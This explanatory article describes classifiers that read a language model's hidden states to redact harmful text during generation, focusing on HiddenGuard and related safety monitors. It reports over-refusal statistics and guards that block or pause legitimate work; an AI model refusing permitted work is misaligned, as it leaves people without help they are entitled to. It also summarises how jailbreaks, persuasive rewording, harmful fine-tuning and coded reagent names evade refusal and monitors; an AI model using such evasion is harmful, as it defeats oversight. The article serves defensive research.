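# Redacting harmful text during generation with classifiers that read a language model's hidden states

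## What is redaction during generation, and what are the alternatives?

Redaction during generation hides the harmful parts of a language model's answer and shows the user the rest. A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. While it writes, a much smaller program scores each piece of the text for harm, and the user sees a marker in place of any piece that scores too high.

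Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the idea most fully in *HiddenGuard*. They criticize the two standard protections, which are training a model to decline harmful requests and placing filters before or after it to block what the training misses. Both usually make a yes-or-no decision. In their example, a model may therefore withhold basic public information about a medicine because someone could misuse it.

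Suppose that someone asks an assistant what an ibuprofen tablet contains and how it works, and that the model, with no protection at all, would write this:

> Each tablet contains ibuprofen, plus fillers and a coating. Ibuprofen eases pain by reducing the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and swelling. DANGEROUS SENTENCE. Taking the tablet with food can make it easier on the stomach.

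The words in capitals stand for one sentence that would help a reader cause harm. The other three sentences could come from the leaflet in the packet, and the person asking has good reason to want them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A short common word is usually one token, while "ibuprofen" may take several. To write an answer, the model takes in all the text so far, including the question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens (HiddenGuard's procedure always takes the most probable), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each token soon after the model produces it, so the user begins to read about fillers and coatings before the model has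 written the dangerous sentence.

Each run passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token, a layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), typically thousands long, updates it using the vectors of earlier tokens, and sends the result to the next layer. That result is the token's hidden state at that layer, also called an activation. Because it depends on earlier tokens, the hidden state for the word "dose" differs between a sentence about safe limits and one about poisoning. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state.

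A model computes a token's own hidden state only when it processes that token as input, one step after generating it. A product that scores each token by its own hidden state before showing it must therefore delay the token by at least one step.

### Probes, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Researchers collect hidden states from texts that already carry labels, then fit the probe to those labels while leaving the language model itself unchanged. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

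score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, if a toy hidden state has three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights are (0.5, 0.4, 1), the products add up to 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1. Adding a constant of −0.6 gives 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.62.

A high score means only that the hidden state resembles those of the training examples labelled harmful. Someone has to choose a threshold, τ, to turn the score into a decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) run their safeguard against misuse whenever the score exceeds τ. The probe flags the toy text if τ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. The probe adds little computation, since the language model has to compute the hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate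 that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model judge the same prompts.

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A false negative is harmful text that the classifier misses, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Raising τ lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

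Since nearly all requests are harmless, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even when the false positive rate is very low. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 requests in every million are harmful and a classifier catches 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it also flags about 3,800 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 40 is correct. At 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one flag in six is correct.

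Those two rates come from tests of classifiers built by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's text filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about nineteen conversations, so the figure is rough. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a successor system flagged 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic. The technical paper on that system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rate and calls the trial a shadow deployment, which ordinarily means that a system judges live traffic without acting on it.

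Developers often prioritise limiting false positives when they set the threshold τ. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary harmless traffic.

With redaction, a false positive on a token hides only a word or so of the ibuprofen answer, whereas a false positive on the request blocks all of it. But a classifier that judges tokens makes far more judgements. At a false positive rate of 1% per token, it would hide an average of three tokens in a harmless 300-token answer. A false negative can also be partial, leaving half of the dangerous sentence on the screen. Under the more lenient of their two measures, Mei and colleagues count a harmful passage as redacted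 once the system has hidden 90% of it, because human volunteers agreed that what remained was sufficiently neutralised. That seems reasonable for a long set of instructions, but less so where the harm lies in a single name or quantity.

### Four treatments of one answer

A model can refuse a request without a separate classifier. Developers train the model to decline certain kinds of request by adjusting its weights, the numbers it computes with. The person asking about ibuprofen then reads something like "I can't help with that" and gets none of the four sentences. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Mei and colleagues imagine a model that declines to help with a "killer slideshow" because it takes the phrase literally.

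The slideshow is an illustration, though, and newer models seem to over-refuse less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026, avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, against 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.6% for GPT-5.4. These are the company's own tests in one field. Developers can also train a model to answer but leave the dangerous part out, so the user gets three good sentences and no marker. Refusal training is therefore less all-or-nothing than Mei and colleagues suggest. But it depends on the model behaving as trained, and attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training.

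An input filter reads the question before the model writes anything. The ibuprofen question looks innocent, so the filter most likely passes it, and the user sees the whole answer, including the dangerous sentence. A filter strict enough to flag questions about medicines would return a refusal notice instead of the answer. No threshold would remove only the dangerous sentence, because the filter sees only the question.

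An output filter checks the model's answer. If it waits for the complete text, it can withhold the whole answer, but every user has to wait. A streaming guard scores the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. The user then sees two sentences about ibuprofen, perhaps the start of the third, and a notice that the answer has stopped, but not the advice about food. How much of the third sentence the user sees depends on how quickly the guard reacts and whether the product holds back the newest tokens until the guard has scored them.

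With token-level redaction, if it works perfectly, the screen shows this:

> Each tablet contains ibuprofen, plus fillers and a coating. Ibuprofen eases pain by reducing the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and swelling. ██████████████ Taking the tablet with food can make it easier on the stomach.

The model continues generating after the redacted text, so the last sentence is kept. HiddenGuard puts the marker only in the user's copy of the text and leaves the original words in the model's working copy. The user can see that something was removed and where.

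### What the classifier reads, how finely it judges, and what a flag does

These treatments differ in several ways at once, so it is easy to credit a benefit to the wrong difference. A designer can choose separately what the classifier reads, how much text each judgment covers, and what happens when it flags something.

A classifier can read either the text or the model's hidden states. Text classifiers are often language models themselves and can check the output of any model. A classifier that reads hidden states, called a probe, works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Either kind of classifier can trigger redaction or an ordinary refusal.

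A classifier can score the request, the answer, the two together (as an exchange classifier does), each sentence or each token. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built produces a score at every token, but each score estimates whether the whole exchange is harmful, given the text up to that point, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. On the ibuprofen answer, such a score should rise during the third sentence and stay high through the fourth, since the exchange still contains the dangerous sentence. That is enough to decide when to stop generating, but deciding which words to hide requires scores that fall again after the harmful text. Mei and colleagues therefore trained their token classifier on text with a label for every token.

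When a classifier flags text, the system can refuse the request, stop the answer, redact the flagged part, replace it, or postpone the decision. In GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling Terra, a flag from the classifiers that read hidden states pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. OpenAI blocks the answer only if that check confirms the harm, so a false positive from the classifiers delays the answer. A system can also replace the whole answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some blocked requests run again on a less capable model, with a notice to the user, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. All of these approaches still inconvenience some harmless users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the Astra model's release, warns that the extra checks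 can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

HiddenGuard is one combination of these choices, and the systems that AI companies have built are others.

| System | What it reads | What it judges | What a flag does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Text | The prompt, and separately the answer as it grows | Blocks |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Hidden states first, then hidden states and text | The exchange so far | Escalates, then refuses |
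| Kramár and colleagues | Hidden states, with a text classifier for doubtful cases in one version | The prompt | Triggers a safeguard against misuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Hidden states, followed by a separate check | The answer in progress | Pauses, then blocks if the check confirms harm |
| Mei and colleagues | Hidden states | The text as a whole, then each token | Redacts |

Redaction of this kind is a research method, described in the peer-reviewed paper *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026. Classifiers that read hidden states, however, are already used in commercial products. Google uses them to detect misuse of Gemini, and OpenAI uses them to escalate and block suspect answers from GPT-5.6.

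## Can a model's hidden states show that its output is harmful?

A model's hidden states can often show that its output is harmful. In several open-weight models, a small probe can detect from the hidden states whether a request is harmful, frequently even when the model goes on to comply. It is much less certain that any particular probe has learned to detect harm rather than something that usually accompanies it.

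### How context enters a hidden state

When a model begins to process a token, the token's vector depends on little more than which token it is, so "kill" starts out much the same in every sentence. Each layer then adds two things to the vector. The first comes from attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to the token itself and to every earlier token, and mixes in information from their vectors in proportion to those weights. The second comes from a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on that one token's vector alone. For the token at position t and layer l:

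h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

After a few layers, the vector for "kill" can reflect who is speaking, what they have asked for and what the sentence has been about.

Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so a token's hidden state can't reflect the text that follows it. The hidden state for "kill" is the same in "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question, as in "How do I kill a neighbour?". A classifier that judges "kill" by its own hidden state must therefore give it the same score in both questions. The hidden states first differ at "Python" and "neighbour".

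### What it means for harm to be linearly readable

A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score p = σ(w · h + b), which exceeds 0.5 exactly when w · h + b is above zero. The points where w · h + b equals zero form a flat boundary, which would be a line if hidden states had two numbers and a plane if they had three. Harm is linearly readable if one such boundary leaves most harmful texts on one side and most harmless texts on the other. This has to hold for texts not used to fit the probe, since a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any 4,097 examples, however they are labeled.

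A large separate network could work out from the words alone whether a text is harmful. If a probe can do this with just a weighted sum of the hidden state, the language model has already done most of the necessary computation. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe how the model's behavior changes.

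### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open-weight chat models: Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B from Meta, and Qwen2 Instruct 7B from Alibaba. They first tested the effect of the special tokens that chat software adds after the user's words to mark where the model's answer should begin. Removing those tokens lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

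This suggested that refusal takes shape largely at the closing tokens, so the researchers compared the hidden states at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last closing token. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful instructions that the model had refused (μ₁) and of harmless instructions that it had accepted (μ₂). They then scored other instructions by

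s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An instruction with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 gets s = 0.2, which places it with the refused harmful group.

Only the models' mistakes can show whether the hidden states track harm or refusal, because in all other cases the models refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the states for harmful instructions that the model had accepted mostly fell with the harmful group, and the states for harmless instructions that it had refused mostly fell with the harmless group. At the last closing token, the states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

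To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones at the last instruction token. They computed a "refusal direction" the same way from refused and accepted instructions at the last closing token. Adding such a vector to the hidden states while the model runs is called steering. Steering Llama 3 with the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests (at layer 9), and steering with the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100% (at layer 11). On the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

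The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. This is weak evidence by itself, because the directions come from different token positions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the hidden states of four other open-weight models vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the closing position. Reblitz-Richardson argues that with so few dimensions, the content of a request and the decision to refuse it will tend to look unrelated anyway.

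A second steering experiment gives stronger evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions encode different things, because they affected the model's answers differently. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, where an unsteered model should answer "No", adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 begin to switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

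The comparison is imperfect because the researchers applied the refusal direction to all the tokens but the harmfulness direction only to those before the question. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when limited to the instruction. They also reworded the question for different models, as small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They still saw similar results on the other models and with other wordings.

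Different kinds of harm may also have different directions. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. In the question experiment, subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model answer "No" for all harmful instructions in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. A linear probe has only one w per score, so a probe trained on one kind of harm may well miss another.

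### When a model complies anyway

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, it can comply with a request that it represents as harmful, and a classifier can still detect that representation. Zhao and colleagues built such a classifier by averaging s over all layers at the last instruction token and flagging the request if the average was positive. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted, it caught 93.9% on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. The signal therefore often remains when a model complies, but in the requests that the classifier missed, it was absent or too weak for this method to detect.

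The classifier's detection rate also depends on the type of jailbreak. Meaningless suffixes optimised by an algorithm to obtain compliance mostly suppressed refusal, and the classifier still flagged at least 91% of those prompts on every model. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score itself, and the classifier flagged between 41.6% and 75% of those prompts. Persuasion may work by making a request look legitimate, in which case the hidden states would also represent it as legitimate.

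The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. Newer models provide related evidence. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, yet the model's moral judgments scored about the same (0.73 against 0.75). GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, could register the harm in a request and then produce reasoning that led it to comply.

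Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger models. It also concerns prompts, whereas redaction needs a signal from the answer. *HARC* (2026) describes one way to look for that signal. The researchers disabled the model's refusal direction so that it would write harmful continuations, then extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from the hidden states of that text. Cunningham and colleagues and Mei and colleagues also used hidden states from answers to train their classifiers.

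### The one-token delay

Reading the answer's hidden states raises the timing problem again, because the model computes a token's hidden state only in the step after it generates the token. *PGuard* (2026) describes a streaming guard from Alibaba that uses the hidden state at position t to judge the text up to and including token t, while the same pass predicts token t + 1.

Take the end of the ibuprofen answer, and suppose that each word is one token:

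| Token the model takes in | Hidden state now available | Token the model generates | Latest token a product can show after scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | "the" | "tablet" | "the" |
| "tablet" | "tablet" | "with" | "tablet" |
| "with" | "with" | "food" | "with" |

The display trails generation by one token. The model has to process "tablet" anyway to generate "with", so the delay needs no extra pass. At 50 tokens a second, it would last about 20 milliseconds, too short to notice.

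A product could avoid the delay by scoring the hidden state used to compute the probabilities for the next token. That state holds some information about what the model is likely to write next, so it might give early warning. But the software may pick any of several tokens from those probabilities, so the same state can lead to a harmless word in one run and a dangerous one in another. A score based on that state therefore cannot show that the chosen word is safe.

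A product must hold back at least one token to check it before showing it. Mei and colleagues define HiddenGuard's router as taking in the hidden states of k tokens on either side of the one it judges. If a product waits for that full window, it has to hold back another k tokens, but it can then tell whether "kill" refers to a Python process or a neighbour before showing the word. *PGuard* offers an option to score only every p-th token, which saves computation but means that up to p tokens may be waiting to be checked. *SentGuard* (2026) holds back a whole sentence in a hidden buffer and checks it while the model writes the next.

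### Which layers to read

A model's early layers have mixed in little context, and its last layers prepare the choice of the next token, so the best place to look for harm could be in between. Several results suggest this. Zhao and colleagues found that steering with the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9 in both Llama models and around layer 13 in Qwen2. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) probed three newer open-weight models about two-thirds of the way through their layers, where they judged the difference between malicious and harmless prompts to be easiest to read linearly.

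A probe can read several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues joined the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it. Such a probe has about 188,000 weights if the model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the round figures used in their example calculation. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat and tested the probe on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained harmful content without being flagged, was about 1.4%. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

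Different layers seem to hold partly different evidence, at least in that model and for that kind of harm. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, so the experiment cannot show which layers are best for locating the harmful words.

*PGuard* combines layers differently. For each token, it computes a weight for each of m selected layers and blends their hidden states into one vector of ordinary length:

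x = g₁h₁ + … + gₘhₘ, where gᵢ = exp(v · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(v · hⱼ)

The vector v is learned, and the weights gᵢ add up to 1. The blend can give the most weight to a middle layer for one token and a late layer for the next, whereas the long-vector probe applies the same weights at every token. The blend's design is based on the finding that the most useful signal can appear at different depths, even within one text.

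### Whose hidden states?

Any language model that processes a text produces hidden states, including one used only as a guard. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the states of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a token classifier on top of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that computes its own states from another model's answer. The Streaming Content Monitor, which *Kelp* (2025) discusses, is a linear probe on last-layer states. It was trained on about 29,000 prompts and responses from several models and is not tied to the model it guards.

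Because a guard model is separate from the model it protects, it has to process every token itself and has no access to the protected model's hidden states during generation. The findings on refusal and harmfulness concern a model's own hidden states, so they provide little support for judging its output with a probe on a different model's states.

Reading hidden states instead of text could matter most when an attacker disguises the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the model referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so a classifier that reads only the answer gets text that looks like a recipe. To write usable instructions in that code, the model presumably has to keep track of what the names stand for, and its hidden states may reveal those meanings. The researchers found that their hidden-state probe's errors overlapped less with a text classifier's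 errors than two text classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. This is consistent with the probe detecting the decoded meanings, but they did not test whether that was the reason.

### Harm, topic or prompt?

The main doubt about all these probes is whether they detect harm itself. Harmful training examples tend to share topics, phrasings and types of prompt, any of which may separate them from harmless examples as well as harm does. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so the task hardly required an understanding of harm.

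The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing. They had also learned alarming words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark that includes the question about killing a Python process.

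Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns. Their experiments support this for probes trained on data where wording alone distinguishes harmful from harmless examples, but don't show that the hidden states lack information about harm. Zhao and colleagues' classifier correctly labeled as harmless 78.5% to 100% of the XSTest questions that the models had refused. Its harmless training examples came from a pool that included other XSTest questions, which probably helped. What a probe learns seems to depend heavily on the contrasts in its training data.

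Better results on unfamiliar datasets would not prove that a probe detects harmfulness itself. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to each prompt, telling the model to classify the input, and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. On datasets outside the training data, this made their probes up to about four percentage points better at ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones. But on two of the three models, an instruction to sort the input into "A" or "B" worked as well as one that named "malicious" and "benign", so the researchers do not claim that the probes detect harmfulness itself.

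*HaloGuard 2.0* points out that in most datasets of responses, almost all the harmful ones are harmful from the start. A guard can therefore take another shortcut and do well on these datasets by looking only at the prompt. Such a guard might work for refusing requests, but it would be useless for redaction.

To tell these possibilities apart, a tester has to keep the prompt and topic fixed and change only the harm. The tester could compare the ibuprofen answer with a copy in which a harmless sentence, similar in wording, replaces the dangerous one. A probe that detects harm will score the dangerous sentence higher than its replacement, while one that detects only the prompt or topic will score them about the same.

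## How does HiddenGuard choose which tokens to redact?

HiddenGuard redacts a token only if one classifier, the activator, has flagged the whole text and another, the router, has flagged that token. Mei and colleagues say they train both classifiers on the language model's hidden states and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They tested the system on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which date from 2023 or 2024 and are small and old by 2026 standards. The details and scores below come from the 2024 version of the paper. The abstract of the 2026 version repeats the main claim, an F1 score of over 90%.

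The HiddenGuard paper argues for using separate classifiers to judge whole texts and single tokens, because a single token's score misses the wider context and training one classifier to do both jobs gives it conflicting objectives. The point about context is weaker for classifiers that read hidden states than for those that read words, since attention has already mixed information from the earlier text into each token's hidden state.

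Combining the two classifiers also reduces mistaken redactions. Suppose the token classifier from the earlier example, which hid about three tokens in every harmless answer, acts only after an activator has flagged the text. If the activator wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the system hides about three tokens per 1,000 harmless answers. However, harmful text stays visible whenever either classifier misses it.

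### The activator

The activator borrows its structure from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. A layer of a language model multiplies vectors by large tables of weights, called matrices. In the three tested models a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a square matrix W that turns one such vector into another has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

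ΔW = BA

A turns the 4,096 numbers into r numbers, and B turns those back into 4,096. HiddenGuard sets r, called the rank, to 64, so A and B together have 524,288 weights, about 3% as many as W. However, a rank of 64 also means the correction can respond to only 64 directions in the hidden state.

Developers normally add BA to W, which changes how the model behaves. Mei and colleagues say that they use it only to produce a signal:

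s = σ(v · BAh)

Here h is the hidden state that represents the text at layer 30, and v is a learned list of weights called the signal vector. HiddenGuard can use several activators, each with its own A, B and v, but the HiddenGuard paper found one sufficient for its data.

If the rank is 1 and A is (1, 0, 1), A reduces the earlier toy hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) to 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If B is (2, −1, 0), it expands that number to (5, −2.5, 0). The dot product with a signal vector of (0.5, 0.5, 1) is then 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, which the sigmoid turns into a signal of about 0.78.

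A linear probe with the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives the same score as the activator for every hidden state, including 1.25 for this one. A full-size activator also has an equivalent linear probe, because v · BAh equals w · h when w = AᵀBᵀv. According to this formula, the activator is a linear probe without a constant, and adjusting the threshold can have the same effect as adding one. The low-rank matrices can affect what the activator learns in training, but they don't let it detect anything that a linear probe could not.

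The formula also takes a single hidden state for the whole text, and Mei and colleagues don't say how they obtain it. They could use the last token's state or an average over all tokens. An average would dilute the effect of one dangerous sentence in a long answer, while the last token's state could reflect that sentence immediately.

All three models have 32 layers, so layer 30 is close to the end. Mei and colleagues chose it after preliminary experiments but do not report the results. They argue that late layers hold more refined information and that the model can continue without waiting for the classifiers, though the display must still wait for them. The steering and probing experiments described earlier found the clearest signs of harm nearer the middle of the network, so a comparison between layers would have been useful.

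### How the activator learns

Training adjusts the activator's weights to reduce a number called a loss. Mei and colleagues took two of their losses from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which describes a way to stop a model from producing harmful text by disrupting its hidden states. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) explains that this method does change the model, through a low-rank update that forces the hidden states for harmful content to become perpendicular to those in the original model.

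Write h for the original hidden state and h′ for the altered one. The losses then have this form:

- for harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h′))
- for harmless text, ‖h − h′‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors

If a harmful text's two states have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.8. The loss falls to zero once the states are perpendicular or point in opposite directions. For harmless text, the loss is zero only if the state has not changed.

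HiddenGuard multiplies the harmful-text loss by α(1 − t/2T) and the harmless-text loss by αt/2T, where t is the current training step, T sets the length of the schedule, and α is a constant. The multipliers start at α and 0, and both reach α/2 if training runs to step T. Training therefore first teaches the update to change harmful states, then gradually puts more weight on preserving harmless ones.

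A separate signal loss trains v. This loss is −ln(s) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one, so at a signal of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11 if the text is harmful and 2.3 if it is not. In the training pseudocode, the signal loss adjusts only v, while the other two losses adjust only A and B. Mei and colleagues say that the harmful-text loss encourages higher signals, but neither s nor v appears in it, so it can affect the signal only indirectly, by making the hidden states easier for v to separate.

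The paper gives conflicting accounts of what the low-rank update does:

| Part of the paper | Signal | Use of BA |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula | σ(v · BAh) | Transforms the hidden state |
| Training pseudocode | σ(v · h) | Added to the model's weights first |
| Inference pseudocode | σ(v · h) | Listed as an input, then not mentioned |

The difference affects the harmless-text loss. If BA transforms the hidden state directly, then h′ = BAh, and training pushes BAh to reproduce h. A rank-64 matrix can do this only for states that lie within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space. If training instead adds BA to W, setting BA to zero leaves every harmless state unchanged.

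The losses therefore make more sense with the training pseudocode, which follows the circuit-breaker method, than with the main formula. A developer could still keep the language model unchanged by running an altered copy of layer 30 beside the original and using the copy only for the signal. Mei and colleagues do not describe this setup.

The main formulas seem to contain another mistake. The harmful-text loss compares the state of a harmful text with a transformed harmless one, and the harmless-text loss does the reverse. A proof in the appendix uses the same harmful text on both sides of the comparison, as the circuit-breaker method does, which is probably what the researchers intended.

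Training ran for 150 steps, the same number as in the original circuit-breaker experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports that the circuit-breaker method needed 500 steps to work properly on the models it studied. With the stated batch size of eight, 150 steps would cover 1,200 examples, fewer than the 3,994 harmful entries in HiddenGuard's training set. They would cover more if each of the four processors handled its own batch, but the HiddenGuard paper doesn't specify this either.

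### The router

Once the activator's signal is high enough, the router scores each token for harm. According to its formula, it takes in 2k + 1 hidden states, the token's own and those of the k tokens on either side. The router is a small transformer encoder whose attention works in both directions, so later tokens can affect a token's score.

The router has one layer and two attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights over the window. A small network with a hidden layer of 512 units then processes each vector, and a final step turns the result into a score, r, between 0 and 1.

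If Mei and colleagues built this layer in the standard way, it has about 71 million weights, with 67 million in the four 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices and about four million in the small network. That is about 1% of the language model's size, but far more than the 4,097 weights in a linear probe on the same layer.

Mei and colleagues trained the router on text with a harm label for every token, which GPT-4o marked first and a later step refined. In most answers harmless tokens far outnumber harmful ones, and the router soon gives most of them low scores. Their individual losses are small but can add up to more than the loss from the few harmful tokens that it misses. To counter this, the researchers used focal loss. Writing p for the predicted probability of harm, the loss for one token is

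- −(1 − p)^γ ln(p), if the token is harmful
- −p^γ ln(1 − p), if the token is harmless

With γ = 0, this is the same kind of loss that trains the activator's signal. Suppose the router gives p = 0.1 to 100 harmless tokens and one harmful token. The harmless tokens contribute a total loss of about 10.5, against 2.3 for the harmful one, even though the router scored only the harmful one badly. With γ = 2, the harmless tokens contribute about 0.1 and the harmful one about 1.9, so training concentrates on the mistake. Mei and colleagues do not report their value of γ.

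HiddenGuard's formulas also apply the sigmoid twice, once to get r and again to get p from r. As written, this would keep p above 0.5 even for the most harmless token, so one of the sigmoids is presumably a mistake.

### From scores to a redacted answer

HiddenGuard redacts a token if s > τ and r > ξ, where τ is the activator's threshold and ξ the router's. Otherwise it shows the token. Mei and colleagues do not report the values of τ and ξ, so take τ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.6 for the ibuprofen answer. Suppose also that the dangerous sentence has ten tokens, D1 to D10. With invented scores, the inference pseudocode could produce this:

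| New token | s, from the text before it | r | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "swelling" | 0.08 | not computed | swelling |
| D1 | 0.10 | not computed | D1 |
| D2 | 0.72 | 0.88 | ██ |
| D3 to D10 | 0.80 or more | 0.80 or more | ██ for each token |
| "Taking" | 0.86 | 0.12 | Taking |
| "the" | 0.85 | 0.05 | the |
| "tablet" | 0.84 | 0.64 | ██ |

The pseudocode doesn't redact the first dangerous token, D1, because it computes s before adding D1 to the text. At that point s is still low, so the router doesn't run. Recomputing s with D1 included, before showing the token, would fix this but add the usual one-token delay. If the user's question had been openly harmful, s might have been high from the start.

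After D10 the signal stays high, partly because the redacted words remain in the model's context. The router can still let "Taking" and "the" through, which the activator alone could not do. The pseudocode recomputes s for every token, so redaction can switch off if the signal drops, and a drop partway through the dangerous sentence would expose the rest of it.

The last row is a false positive, since "tablet" is harmless here. It also shows another conflict in the paper. Mei and colleagues say that a combined score, the activator's signal multiplied by the router's score r, guides the decision, but their decision rule uses r alone. For "tablet", the combined score is 0.84 × 0.64 ≈ 0.54, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the word would stay visible. The decision rule hides it because r is 0.64.

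The formula and pseudocode for the router differ even more. The formula includes k later tokens, but the pseudocode passes only the current token's hidden state to the router and then prints or hides the token immediately. With only one vector in the window, there are no others for attention to compare it with, so the router becomes an ordinary small network that reads one hidden state at a time.

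Waiting for the k later tokens would delay the output by only a fifth of a second if k = 10 and the model generates 50 tokens a second. Few users would mind, and the whole-sentence buffer in *SentGuard* usually causes a longer delay. But Mei and colleagues do not give k or mention a buffer. They measured redaction on existing texts, where later tokens are already available, so their scores may come from full windows that the pseudocode does not provide.

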